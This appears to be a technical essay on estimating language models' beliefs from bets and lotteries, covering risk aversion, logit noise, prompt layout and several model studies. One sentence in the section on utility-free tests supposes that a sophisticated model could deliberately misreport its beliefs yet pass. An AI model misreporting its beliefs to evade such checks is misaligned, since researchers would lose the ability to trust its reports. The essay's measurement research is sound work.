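log L(r, λ, p) = Σ over lotteries [y log P + (1−y) log(1−P)] + Σ over event bets [y log P + (1−y) log(1−P)]

Joint estimation maximises this sum. Each event adds a credence to estimate, while r and λ stay the same for all questions. The next table shows why the lottery block is still necessary. It gives the probability of taking the event bet for two very different models, both with λ = 10.

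| Sure sum | r = 0.5, p = 0.60 | r = 0, p = 0.36 |
|---|---|---|
| $9 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| $16 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| $25 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| $36 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $49 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| $64 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| $81 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The columns differ only slightly, but software given only the event bets would still return estimates of r and p. Those estimates would depend on the assumption that errors follow the logit curve exactly, and nobody has reason to believe that the curve is accurate to within a few percentage points.

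### Two faults in noisy choice models

If the researcher does not put utility on a common scale, the logit rule can predict that a more risk-averse chooser gambles more often. Suppose we use u(x) = x^(1-r) in dollars, set λ to 1 and offer a sure $50 against an even chance of $100. At r = 0.5, the sure sum has a utility advantage of 2.07, and the rule predicts that the chooser takes it 89% of the time. For a more risk-averse chooser, with r = 0.9, the advantage is only 0.69 and the prediction falls to 67%.

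Wilcox (2008), in *Stochastically more risk averse*, traced this fault to the arbitrary scale of utility. A higher r changes which option a person prefers, but it does not guarantee a larger utility difference in favour of the safe one. Wilcox's remedy, contextual utility, divides this difference by the gap in utility between the best and worst payoffs in the pair. Both student experiments used this scaling. In the example, the advantages become 0.21 and 0.43, in the right order. The constructed battery already has this property because its best and worst payoffs are always $100 and nothing. In a well-known set of lottery choices, Wilcox found that contextual utility predicted behaviour better than the usual alternatives.

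A related fault can bias the estimate of r itself. Above some value of r, the model predicts a higher chance of choosing the riskier gamble as r rises. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) proved in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* that this happens in every model that adds independent random noise to standard power or exponential expected utilities, for any pair of gambles in which one is riskier. In their example, the choice is between a sure $5 and a gamble that pays $60 with a 10% chance and $1 otherwise. The predicted probability of gambling falls until r reaches 0.75, then rises. Two values of r can therefore produce the same choice frequency, and the model can detect risk aversion only up to a limit.

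Using choices from 253 people, Apesteguia and Ballester estimated r at 0.66 with the standard model, which has this fault, and 0.75 with a model that avoids it. Among the most risk-averse people, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87. For the $36 bet, using an r of 0.75 instead of 0.66 would raise the corrected credence from 0.71 to 0.77.

Apesteguia and Ballester put the noise in r rather than in the utilities. In this random parameter model, r varies slightly from one choice to the next, and the chooser maximises expected utility exactly, given the current r. A model with p = 0.60 is indifferent between the event bet and a sure $25 at r = 0.63, so it takes the bet whenever its current r is below that. Contextual utility is enough for the constructed battery, but Apesteguia and Ballester show that it does not solve the problem for pairs with more than three possible payoffs. Buchanan and Foster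 avoided the problem in their portfolio task by using a utility function that changes linearly with the risk parameter.

### How error in r reaches the credence

Suppose the lottery block gives r = 0.5 with a standard error of 0.08, and the event bets would give p = 0.60 with a standard error of 0.03 if we knew r exactly. Since p = 0.36^(1-r), a small increase in r raises p by 0.60 × ln(1/0.36) = 0.61 times as much. Uncertainty about r therefore contributes 0.61 × 0.08 = 0.049 to the standard error of p. If the two errors are independent, the total standard error is √(0.049² + 0.03²) = 0.057.

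Fitting in two steps can hide this. A researcher who estimates r, fixes it at 0.5 and then fits p will report a 95% interval of 0.54 to 0.66 and conclude that the model's probability that the bill passes is above 0.5. The correct interval is 0.49 to 0.71, which includes values below 0.5. Two-step fitting can give the right interval if the researcher adds the missing variance, or resamples both blocks and repeats both steps each time. Joint estimation includes that variance automatically.

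The error in r also shifts the estimated credence for every event in the same direction. Suppose the model accepts $36 for one bet and $64 for another, which at r = 0.5 gives credences of 0.60 and 0.80. If r is really 0.58, the credences are 0.65 and 0.83. Asking more lottery questions reduces this shared error, but asking about more events does not. If λ is known to be 10 and every question is set at the point of indifference, 13 choices on the 50% lottery would give the standard error of 0.08 on r, and 44 event bets would give the standard error of 0.03 on p with r held fixed. Splitting the same 57 questions into 27 lotteries and 30 event bets would reduce the total error on p from 0.057 to 0.050.

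In joint estimation, event bets that do not fit the assumed model can pull r away from the value that fits the lotteries, which distorts the credence for every other event. A sensible precaution is to also estimate r from the lotteries alone, and to distrust the joint fit if the two values differ by much.

### Putting the questions to a model

These calculations treat each answer as an independent piece of evidence. Whether that is reasonable depends on how the researcher asks the questions.

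Unlike a person, a language model has no memory of its earlier answers unless they are in its context window, the text available to it while it answers. Yamin and colleagues asked for probabilities and decisions in separate windows so that one answer could not influence the other. Small additions to the prompt can also change a model's answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked models for the probabilities of related events, one question per session, and calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers. Describing two stocks in the prompt instead of one made the probabilities less coherent, even when the calculation used only one stock's events. Irrelevant details could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

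Putting questions in separate windows can also change a model's measured risk attitude. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, offered models an even chance of 20 tokens against sure amounts from 5 to 15. The sure amount that Claude Opus 5 valued as much as the gamble differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether all the amounts appeared in one prompt or each had its own. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 showed no such difference. If a model was risk neutral in one layout and its sure amount was 1.46 tokens lower in the other, r in the second layout would be 0.19, and the $36 bet would imply a credence of 0.44 instead of 0.36. Both blocks therefore need the same layout. The study's text calls Opus 5 the most stable of the four models, but its figures measure variation, so they show the opposite.

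The order of the options moved Opus 5's answer by 0.95 tokens and left the other three unchanged. Asking every question in both orders largely cancels a preference for one position, and a position term in the logit rule can measure it. Refusals should also be recorded. Claude Opus 5.5 refused a question about its own autonomy 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option came first. Discarding the refusals would leave answers almost entirely from the order with the sure option first.

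Repeating a prompt often adds little. Mikaelson and colleagues asked each question 50 times and found that most frontier models switch abruptly from always gambling to always taking the money. Fifty identical answers are then about as informative as one, but the likelihood treats them as 50 independent observations, so the standard error is far too small. If the model always takes the event bet over $30 and always prefers $40 to the bet, then at r = 0.5 we know only that its credence lies between 0.55 and 0.63. New sums between $30 and $40 would narrow the range, and new wordings would show whether the switching point is stable. The standard errors in the betting study accounted for the similarity of each student's answers. The equivalent for a single language model is to group answers by prompt.

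For models with public weights, one reading of the model's scores may replace hundreds of sampled answers. Buchanan and Foster read the scores that a model assigns to the answer labels "A" and "B" before it picks one. At temperature 1 (temperature controls how random the output is), the difference between the two scores is the log-odds of the choice, which the logit rule sets equal to λ × [q − (s/100)^(1-r)]. For closed models, Buchanan and Foster estimated the same quantities from repeated answers. The scores are less useful when a model reasons before it answers, because the reasoning may already have determined the choice, so the researcher has to sample the reasoning as well. Temperature also changes λ. Halving the temperature doubles the measured sensitivity of single-token answers, so both blocks must use the same temperature.

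The remaining decision concerns hypothetical payoffs. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), models bet a fictional currency called LLMCoin on forecasts. Qwen 3 Max Thinking staked the minimum of one coin on every question in the first round of one run. These minimum stakes could reflect caution or low confidence, and we cannot tell which without lotteries in the same currency.

A designer cannot make the coins real but can describe them the same way throughout the battery. When Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their tokens would determine something further, such as computing resources or money for a person, eight of nine models changed their choices. Of 20 statistically reliable changes, 18 were toward caution. Choices can also depend on who benefits. Kimi K3 valued the gamble at 9.60 tokens when playing for itself and 7.76 when playing for a human (r = 0.06 and r = 0.27). If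 the lotteries were for the model and the event bets were for a client, an analyst would infer a credence of 0.38 from the $36 answer, when the right figure is 0.47. The lotteries and event bets should also have prizes of similar size, since four frontier models became more risk averse as the average payoff rose from $10 to $10 million.

### Correcting with a curve, and testing the result

Theo Offerman, Joep Sonnemans, Gijs van de Kuilen and Peter Wakker published a correction in 2009 that does not need a utility function. They first asked people for quadratic-rule reports on events with known chances, which produces a calibration curve showing what a person reports for each chance. To correct the person's report on an uncertain event, the researcher uses the curve to find the known chance that gives the same report. If someone reports 75% when the stated chance is 81%, a report of 75% on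 an election implies a credence of 81%.

Andersen and colleagues praise this approach because it works under many theories of choice, but note that it requires the same person to do the same task with the same incentives in both parts. Their own method can take risk attitudes from a different task, or even from other people in the same population. Estimating the curve also takes many questions per person, and the curve cannot be inverted where people give the same report, usually 50%, for a range of chances.

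These drawbacks are smaller for a language model, which can answer hundreds of questions without tiring. In the constructed battery, the model would value a 50% chance of $100 at $25, a 60% chance at $36 and a 70% chance at $49. An event bet that it values at $36 therefore matches a stated chance of 60%, and the researcher doesn't need to estimate r. A researcher can also ask the model directly which stated chance of $100 is as attractive as the event bet. Like the utility-based correction, both procedures assume that the model treats unknown chances as it treats known ones.

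A battery should also include events whose probability the experimenter knows but does not state. For example, the model might bet on whether two fair dice will total 7 or less, which has a probability of 21/36, or about 0.58. If the corrected credence is 0.58, the correction has worked for a case where the model can calculate the answer. If it is 0.45, the model may have miscalculated the probability, or the r from the lotteries may not apply to bets. Asking the model for the probability in a separate window helps distinguish these explanations.

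Anyone who can count the outcomes in the dice question knows the chance, so the question does not test how the model treats unknown chances. Showing the model ten draws from an urn whose mixture only the experimenter knows would be closer to the bingo cages. But the model's credence could then differ from the true chance, just as a student's could after a 10-second look. It is better to use both kinds of event and to treat only a failure on the dice as clear evidence of a fault in the model's arithmetic or in the correction.

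## How much the lottery choices help: Helzner's simulations and two language models

Choices between lotteries with stated chances identify a chooser's utilities, but a realistic number of lotteries may still leave those utilities poorly estimated. Helzner simulated choosers with known beliefs and utilities and found that the lotteries barely improved the estimates. However, the simulated choosers answered almost at random and the lotteries weren't selected to be informative, so lotteries could help more under other conditions.

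### Choices with unknown chances only

Helzner's basic model covers what we'll call uncertain choices, in which the chooser picks from a menu of options with no stated chances. Each option leads to one of several consequences, ranked from the worst, with a utility of 0, to the best, with a utility of 1. With three consequences, only the middle utility, v, is unknown. It describes the chooser's risk preferences, as r does in the power function. If the consequences were $0, $25 and $100, v = 0.5 would correspond to r = 0.5.

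Beliefs are more complicated. The constructed battery has one credence per event, but Helzner describes each option by a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that a single rule turns features into credences. The rule gives each consequence a score, which is a weighted sum of the option's features, and then converts the scores into probabilities:

credence in consequence k = exp(score of k) / sum of exp(score) over all consequences

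The weights are unknown. Any given set of weights determines each option's expected utility, and the chooser picks an option with probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected utility), where λ is choice sensitivity. This is the logit rule for menus of any size.

Expected utility multiplies credences by utilities, which makes the two hard to separate. Suppose a chooser with v = 0.4 gives an option a 30% chance of the best consequence and a 50% chance of the middle one. Its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. A more pessimistic chooser with v = 0.6, who gives the best consequence a 20% chance and the middle one a 50% chance, gets the same expected utility, 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5. We can't distinguish the two choosers by their choices about this option. With many options, a difference in v no longer exactly offsets a difference in credences, because the same weights must produce all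 the credences, but Helzner found that the offset is close enough to leave both beliefs and utilities uncertain.

Helzner drew true values at random, simulated choices from them and then tried to recover the values. The estimation is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the unknowns, and updates it on the choices. A 90% credible interval contains 90% of the updated probability. In 50 runs, the intervals for λ contained the true value 45 times, matching the expected 90%, and were narrow enough to be useful except at high values of λ. The intervals for the belief weights and utilities were wide, and the errors in the two were correlated. Joint estimation can represent this kind of trade-off but cannot remove it. Abels and colleagues also assume that preferences and errors are independent in the prior, and allow them to become dependent after updating on the observed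 moves.

Simulation-based calibration, a common check on Bayesian models, does not detect the problem. It repeats the exercise many times (999 here) and tests whether the intervals contain the true values as often as they should. Helzner's model passed for beliefs, utilities and λ. But if v is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the interval from 0.05 to 0.95 contains it 90% of the time before any choices are made. Someone who publishes credences from a choice battery should therefore also report how much the data narrowed the intervals.

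### Why varied lotteries identify the utilities

The extended model adds lotteries over the same consequences to the likelihood. A lottery's expected utility depends on its stated chances and on v, but not on the belief weights.

*Adding Risky Choices*, a report on Helzner's project site, gives a simple example. The chooser decides between the middle consequence for certain, worth v, and an even chance of the best and the worst, worth 0.5. Someone who always maximises expected utility and takes the sure consequence must have v above 0.5.

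A noisy chooser has to answer at least one more question, because λ is also unknown. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of taking the sure consequence are λ(v − 0.5) when the gamble offers a 50% chance of the best consequence, and λ(v − 0.8) when it offers an 80% chance. Suppose the chooser takes the sure consequence 73% of the time in the first case and 12% in the second. The log-odds are then about 1 and −2. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.3λ = 3, so λ is 10 and v is 0.6.

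The lotteries must also vary enough to identify the utilities. If they all gave the same chance of the middle consequence, v would cancel out of every comparison, and the researcher could not estimate it from any number of choices. In general, there must be at least as many lotteries as consequences. The differences between the lotteries must cover every direction in which the chances can vary, and the menus must connect all the lotteries. Helzner proves that choices among such lotteries identify both λ and the utilities. The 15 lotteries in the simulation meet these conditions.

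### The matched simulation

In each of the 100 runs, Helzner drew a new set of true values and simulated 50 uncertain choices and 50 lottery choices by the same chooser, then fitted the models to different parts of these data. The main comparison is between 50 uncertain choices and 25 uncertain choices plus 25 lottery choices, so that only the type of choice changes. A further comparison uses 25 uncertain choices alone.

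| Change in the data | Quantity | Effect | 90% interval for the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 uncertain choices become 50 | error in λ | 27.1% lower | 15.0% to 38.5% lower |
| 25 of the 50 uncertain choices become lotteries | error in λ | 8.1% higher | 22.0% higher to 6.8% lower |
| 25 of the 50 uncertain choices become lotteries | width of utility intervals | 0.8% narrower | 0.6% to 1.2% narrower |
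| 25 of the 50 uncertain choices become lotteries | error in utilities | 0.3% lower | 4.0% higher to 4.5% lower |

Replacing half of the data with lottery choices barely improved the utility estimates, even though lotteries are supposed to reveal utilities. The estimate of λ depended on the number of choices but not detectably on their type. Helzner writes that the belief weights improved with lotteries but gives no figure, so the simulation doesn't show how much lotteries help with credences, the main interest here.

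Helzner describes the benefit of lotteries more strongly than the matched simulation justifies. A caption in *Adding Risky Choices* calls the improvement in the utilities dramatic, and the project's index page, *SEU Sensitivity* (2026), lists as a central finding that lotteries resolve the confusion between utilities and beliefs. The matched simulation supports that finding only in the sense that unlimited data would resolve the confusion.

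### Noisy choosers and uninformative lotteries

The simulated choosers had a median λ of 1, and the best and worst options in their menus typically differed by about 0.52 in expected utility. A chooser with λ = 1 picks the better of two options that far apart only 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so each choice gives little information about the chooser's risk preferences or beliefs.

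A question of this type is most informative when the chooser is nearly indifferent between the sure middle consequence and an even chance of the best and the worst. If λ is known, n independent answers to such a question give v a standard error of about 2/(λ√n), which is 0.4 for λ = 1 and 25 answers. The prior in the simulation spreads v evenly between 0 and 1, so its standard deviation is 0.29. The researcher would therefore learn less about v from 25 ideal questions than the prior already assumed. With λ = 10, the same 25 answers would give a standard error of 0.04.

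The lotteries were also far from ideal, because the simulation drew their chances at random. Two random lotteries often give similar chances of the middle consequence, so the choice between them reveals little about v. If every combination of chances is equally likely, an average pair provides about one ninth as much information about v as the ideal question does. The 0.8% improvement is roughly what one should expect from asking a nearly random chooser a few such questions. Helzner suggests studying the ideal question in future work, and warns that better lotteries help less when λ is small.

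The same arithmetic applies to the constructed battery, where 13 lottery choices and 44 event bets were enough at λ = 10. The information in a choice near indifference grows with the square of λ, so a chooser with λ = 1 would need 1,300 lottery choices and 4,400 event bets for the same precision. Utilities run from 0 to 1 in both designs, so the comparison is fair.

Language models seem to be closer to the battery's assumption, or to exceed it. Helzner's estimates of λ for two real models mostly lie between 50 and 110. The options in those menus were more alike, so the raw numbers overstate the difference, but the difference is still large. For the urn gambles described below, the prior implies a typical gap of about 0.11 between the best and worst options. At that gap, even the lowest estimate for GPT-4o, 52, implies that the model chooses the best option over the worst more than 99% of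 the time.

A highly sensitive chooser, such as one with λ = 100, gives informative answers only near its switching point, which the researcher doesn't know in advance. The researcher can find it by basing each question on the previous answers, halving the range of possible values for v each time. If the answers were perfectly consistent, five questions would narrow v to a range of about 0.03. A language model could also answer many more than twenty-five questions, although repeating the same question to a consistent model adds little information.

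### When no amount of data would reveal the beliefs

Poor precision makes beliefs hard to measure, and some designs cannot identify them at all. Suppose that lottery choices have already fixed λ and the utilities, with the middle consequence at v = 0.6, and that uncertain choices show that an option has an expected utility of 0.6. The chooser may be certain of the middle consequence, or may give the best a 60% chance and the worst a 40% chance. Many other beliefs also fit, because there are two free probabilities and only one expected utility to determine them.

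The rule that turns features into credences can help, because the same weights apply to every option. Choices reveal differences in expected utility between options, which Helzner calls contrasts. To check whether every change to the weights would alter at least one contrast, Helzner compares the number of independent changes that do, called the rank, with the number of unknown weights.

Each option in the simulated design has five features, so three consequences require 15 weights. Adding the same amount to every consequence's score leaves the credences unchanged, so only 10 count as unknowns. Fifteen options give up to 14 independent contrasts. Helzner computed the rank at 20 random settings of the weights and found 10 every time. Beliefs are therefore identified there, at least locally, meaning that no slightly different set of weights would give the same choices.

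The designs for real models had 32 features and 30 options. This gives 64 unknown weights with three consequences and 96 with four, but the 30 options provide only 29 contrasts. With three consequences, the weights can change in 35 independent directions without affecting any choice probability. More answers about the same 30 options would not resolve this ambiguity, and neither would lotteries, which contain no information about the weights.

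An ordinary event bet avoids this problem. It has only two outcomes, and the model chooses between it and a sure sum whose utility is already known from the lottery choices, so ten events require only ten credences and ten switching points. Helzner's menus contain only uncertain options, so the choices never compare an option directly with something of known value. However, event bets don't let us predict the model's credence in a new event from its description, which Helzner's rule would allow if the weights were identified.

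### GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Helzner applied the model without lotteries to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024 and now several generations old. Each model did two tasks:

- In the insurance task, it chose which of several claims to send for investigation, from a pool of 30. The three consequences were that neither, one or both of two investigators would agree that the claim deserved it.
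- In the urn task, it chose among 30 gambles that paid between $0 and $3, some with clear chances and some with ambiguous ones.

The language model first wrote a short assessment of every claim or gamble. A separate embedding model converted each assessment into a list of numbers, which a standard statistical method reduced to 32 features. The language model then chose from menus of two to four options. Helzner collected 300 choices at each of five temperatures, from about 100 problems shown in three orders.

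The aim was to test whether a higher temperature lowers λ. The table gives the estimated change in λ for each one-unit increase in temperature.

| Model and task | Change in λ | 90% credible interval | Probability that λ falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −24.6 | −52.4 to −6.7 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, urns | −38.4 | −72.1 to −10.0 | 0.98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −2.9 | −42.9 to 30.8 | 0.56 |
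| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −15.0 | −52.2 to 19.6 | 0.77 |

GPT-4o became less sensitive to expected utility in both tasks. The results for Claude are inconclusive. Helzner calculated that the insurance study could reliably detect only a change of about 36 or more, so it would probably have missed an effect as large as GPT-4o's. The probability that GPT-4o's sensitivity declined more steeply than Claude's on insurance claims is 0.82, which is suggestive at best. These conclusions held under three alternative priors for λ.

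λ reflects more than the randomness of sampling. If each choice depended on a single sampled token, raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.5 would reduce λ by 80%. On the urns, GPT-4o's λ fell by only about half, from 107 to 52. At a temperature of zero, where sampling adds almost no randomness, the estimate was only 110. Some of the apparent noise may come from GPT-4o responding to the order of the options or to details of the assessments that the 32 features miss. The prior also discourages very high values of λ. Temperature affects the written assessments too, so a fall in λ may start with them. Helzner therefore treats λ as a property of the whole procedure and uses it only to compare conditions within one task.

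These experiments do not measure credences. The belief weights are not identified, and a dislike of ambiguous urns would show up in the model as pessimism about them.

### Lotteries put to GPT-4o

Another report on Helzner's site, *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity*, gave lotteries to a real model. GPT-4o chose among 30 lotteries over the three insurance consequences, with stated chances such as 90%, 5% and 5%. It made 300 of these choices at each temperature, except that Helzner could not interpret one answer. Helzner fitted them jointly with the 300 existing choices between claims. Of the work on language models described here, this comes closest to the complete design, but the report gives only the estimated sensitivities, not the utilities or credences.

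When one λ was used for both kinds of choice, adding the lotteries cut the standard deviation of its estimate by about half. Doubling the number of independent choices would normally cut it by only about 30%. But the lotteries also lowered the estimate, and in these data lower estimates of λ tend to be less uncertain, so the extra precision does not show that a lottery choice is more informative about λ than a choice under uncertainty.

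The joint fit also tested whether one λ is enough for both kinds of choice. *Generalizing Sensitivity* (2026) describes two alternatives, a separate λ for each kind of choice or a λ for lotteries that is a fixed multiple of the other. It suggests that people may choose less sharply when they must work out the chances themselves, or more sharply if that kind of problem is familiar. The students in the election study seemed to choose less sharply in the bets than in the lotteries.

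GPT-4o's sensitivity was instead higher for insurance claims than for lotteries. At a temperature of zero, the separate estimates of λ were about 70 for claims and 41 for lotteries. When Helzner estimated the ratio of lottery to claim sensitivity directly, its median ranged from 0.71 to 0.94 across temperatures, although some credible intervals included 1. The prior for this ratio is centred on 1 and probably pulled the estimates toward it, since the separate estimates at temperature zero imply a ratio of about 0.6.

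Simulating new choices from the fitted models gives further evidence against a shared λ. With a shared λ, the simulated lottery choices matched the fitted model's predicted favourite at least as often as GPT-4o's actual choices did in 71% to 96% of simulations, depending on the temperature. The shared value was therefore too high for the lotteries. (One caption in the report suggests it was too low, but this reverses the meaning of the test.) Using separate values fixed this. The report does not compare how well the models predict choices left out of the fit, which would be a stronger test.

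The difference may come from the statistical model rather than from GPT-4o. With 32 features for 30 claims, the rule for beliefs can fit almost any pattern of credences and is constrained only by the prior. Fitting it can partly adjust the credences to match GPT-4o's choices, which makes those choices look more consistent with expected utility and raises λ. The chances in the lotteries are fixed, so they can't be adjusted this way. Helzner lists this among several possible explanations. Another is that GPT-4o handles numerical chances less well than descriptions in words. A fairer test would present the same 30 profiles twice, once with stated chances and once with chances that GPT-4o has to infer.

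In a battery of event bets, a wrong λ matters most when the sure sums all lie on one side of the switching point, the sum at which the model takes the bet half the time. In the constructed battery, the model takes the event bet over a sure $25 with probability 0.73. If a researcher asked about no other sum, this answer would imply a credence of 0.50 + 1/λ. If λ is really 10 for event bets, the credence is 0.60, but a researcher who uses a λ of 5.9 from the lotteries (the same proportion as 41 to 70) would estimate 0.67. Asking about sums on both sides of the switching point largely prevents this error, because the switching point does not depend on λ. With such questions, a researcher can also estimate a separate λ for each block, though the extra parameter can make the fit less stable. In the simulations in *Generalizing Sensitivity*, 2 of 50 runs with separate sensitivities failed a standard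 convergence test, compared with none for a shared one.

The existing lottery data may be good enough to estimate GPT-4o's utilities. By the same rough arithmetic as before, 100 choices between random pairs of lotteries, with a λ of 41, would give the middle utility a standard error of about 0.04. This assumes that GPT-4o's answers follow the logit rule, and it counts the three orderings of each problem as one answer. The estimated utilities would describe how GPT-4o values agreement between insurance investigators, so they couldn't be used to correct bets on money. The data still couldn't be used to estimate credences, because the claims are compared only with each other and have too many unknown weights. To estimate credences, a researcher would have to offer choices between each claim and lotteries with stated chances, with a payoff that depends on a single yes-or-no question, such as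 whether both investigators will agree.

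## Inferring one belief from sixteen prompts without measuring risk attitude

A researcher can also study a model's beliefs without offering it any lotteries. Two studies from 2026 compare a model's stated probabilities with its decisions and allow any utility function that makes the two consistent. Yamin and colleagues test whether such a function exists. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) estimates a belief for each case and uses it to predict decisions. Neither study measures risk attitude. Without that measurement, the methods are enough for some purposes, but the numerical scale of the beliefs depends on the model's own reports.

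### Two tests that allow any utility function

Suppose a model assigns each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease and, in separate context windows, diagnoses the disease in some of them. However the model weighs missed diagnoses against false alarms, the patients it diagnoses should be no more likely to be ill than the others. If they are more likely, the decisions contain information about the disease that the stated probability leaves out.

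Write p for the stated probability, A for the action and Y for the outcome. The first test is whether A and Y are independent once p is known:

P(A | p, Y) = P(A | p)

The second test is whether choices move in one direction as p rises. Let q_a(p) be the share of choices that go to action a at stated probability p, and let d_a be the utility of that action when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. The sum of q_a(p) × d_a over all actions must never fall as p rises, and must rise wherever the choice shares change. Yamin and colleagues do not know d_a, so they search for values that satisfy this condition, and a model fails only if there are none.

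Both conditions hold for any agent that chooses its choice probabilities to maximise expected utility minus a convex penalty, including agents that follow the logit rule. Yamin and colleagues also prove a near-converse, that data passing both tests could have come from such an agent with p as its true belief. Risk aversion cannot explain a failure of the first test. Their proof extends to prospect theory, in which people weight losses more than gains and distort probabilities, because a patient's details still affect the choice only through the belief.

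The proofs assume that utility depends on the action and the outcome but not on the patient. A model might assign lower utility to a missed diagnosis when the patient is older, and so diagnose older patients more readily. Because older patients are ill more often, it would then fail the first test even if its reports were accurate. Yamin and colleagues reply that no observation can separate such a preference from a belief, and that without the assumption any behaviour would pass.

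The tests also can't detect whether a model has scaled all its reports up or down. Suppose a model has credences of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and reports them as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Each report still identifies one credence and the order is unchanged, so the model passes both tests. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting.

### Results from four clinical settings

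Yamin and colleagues used records of structural heart disease and diabetes, and two probability models of infant illness built by a paediatric expert, one for fever and one for crying. They drew 200 patients in each setting and asked the language model every question five times. The model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

All 16 combinations of model and setting failed the first test. To measure the size of the failures, Yamin and colleagues predicted the outcome from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the action together. The table shows how much adding the action reduced squared prediction error on average, and in how many settings choices clearly moved in one direction.

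| Model | Reduction in error | 95% interval | Settings with a clear trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | −1.2% to 13.5% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 1.3% to 8.5% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | −4.8% to 15.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 6.1% to 24.3% | 2 of 4 |

Only Llama 4 Scout's choices on fever clearly violated the second test, and the violation was small. The other six combinations without a clear trend were consistent with choices that never move the wrong way. Yamin and colleagues conclude that the probabilities the strongest models state are imperfect but informative summaries of what their decisions reveal.

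Some of the failures may come from noise in the reports. If a model rounds a credence of 0.33 to 0.30 when it answers, its decision can still reflect 0.33. Recalibrating the probabilities against the outcomes did not remove the failures, but recalibration cannot recover details lost to rounding. A researcher can reduce this problem by asking about the same case in many ways.

### One belief for each case

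Smolin and Wilder gave nine language models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains. In the medical domain, the model decides whether to screen a patient for chronic kidney disease. The second domain consists of transcripts of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy among them. In the third, the model forecasts which of two conditions in a social science experiment produces the higher average response.

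Three of the prompts ask how likely the event is, one as a number and two as a choice among five categories. The other 13 ask for decisions. One of these is a plain decision, such as whether to screen, and the rest come in matched sets of three. For example, the model decides:

- whether to screen, if it should do so when the probability of disease is at least 20%
- whether to screen, if missing a case costs four times as much as screening a healthy patient
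- whether to accept a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise

A risk-neutral chooser would say yes to all three at a credence of 20% or more. For the other sets, the thresholds are 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

The statistical model assigns each case one unobserved belief, z, between 0 and 1. The stated probability varies around z, with an average equal to z. For each decision:

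log-odds of saying yes = α + β × log[z/(1−z)]

Every decision has its own α and β, and β must be positive, so a higher belief always makes a yes answer more likely. The fitted threshold is the belief z at which the probability of a yes answer is one half, where log[z/(1−z)] = −α/β. For example, if α is 2.77 and β is 2, the threshold is 0.20.

Smolin and Wilder estimated these parameters on four fifths of the cases and tested them on the rest. For each test case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then used the decisions to predict the likelihood answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and explained 60% to 90% of the variance. Scores were much lower for weaker models, whose probability of choosing yes rose only slightly with the inferred belief. The strongest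 models came close to switching from no to yes at a single value of z.

The fitted α and β come from examples of the same decision, so good predictions could depend on having seen that decision before. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted a version with the same α and β for every framing:

log-odds of saying yes = α + β × (log[z/(1−z)] − log[t/(1−t)])

Here t is the threshold that the instructions imply for a risk-neutral chooser. They fitted this version to two of the three framings, or two of the three domains, and tested it on the third. For the most capable models, the ranking scores stayed close to 1 and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variance, even when the framing and the domain were both new. The predictions explained less when z came only from the likelihood answers and Werewolf was the new domain. Predictions for weaker models worsened much more.

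The stated numerical probability alone contained most of the information in z. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance of all the other answers combined. For example, if the other answers together rank 90% of pairs correctly, where chance is 50%, a 90% share means that the stated probability alone ranks 86% correctly. The stated probability summarized z less well for weak models.

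Adding a second unobserved number for each case did not improve the predictions, and neither did more flexible curves. The language models may still have a risk attitude. A constant risk attitude moves the thresholds in the same way for every case, so α absorbs it without a second number.

Smolin and Wilder also repeated the first of Yamin and colleagues' tests with z in place of the stated probability. For highly capable models, they found average violations below 5%, relative to how common the outcome was. This version is probably easier to pass, because the estimate of z already uses the decision under test.

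A single model's belief in this sense can also change as the model reasons. In an experiment with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, Smolin and Wilder sampled several passages of reasoning about each case and asked for a probability after each one. Roughly half of the variation in the answers about a case depended on which passage preceded the answer. Offering a model event bets in separate context windows would therefore measure an average over several lines of reasoning.

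### Higher thresholds for bets

Smolin and Wilder often found a higher threshold for accepting a bet than for the equivalent decision in another framing. Of the three models whose thresholds they plot, GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest, is closest to the instructed values, followed by Qwen3 32B and then Gemma 3 4B. The framing effects largely disappear in the strongest models. In a footnote, they say risk aversion could explain different behaviour in bets, but they take no position.

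Whether curvature is a plausible explanation depends on how many points the model assumes it has before the bet, which the prompt does not state. With W points at the start and a possible gain of g, a chooser with power utility accepts if:

p × (W+g)^(1-r) + (1−p) × (W−1)^(1-r) ≥ W^(1-r)

The table gives the lowest acceptable credence at r = 0.5.

| Gain if the event happens | Risk neutral | r = 0.5, starting with 1 point | r = 0.5, starting with 100 points |
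|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 33.3% | 57.7% | 33.5% |
| 4 points | 20.0% | 44.7% | 20.2% |
| 9 points | 10.0% | 31.6% | 10.2% |
| 19 points | 5.0% | 22.4% | 5.2% |

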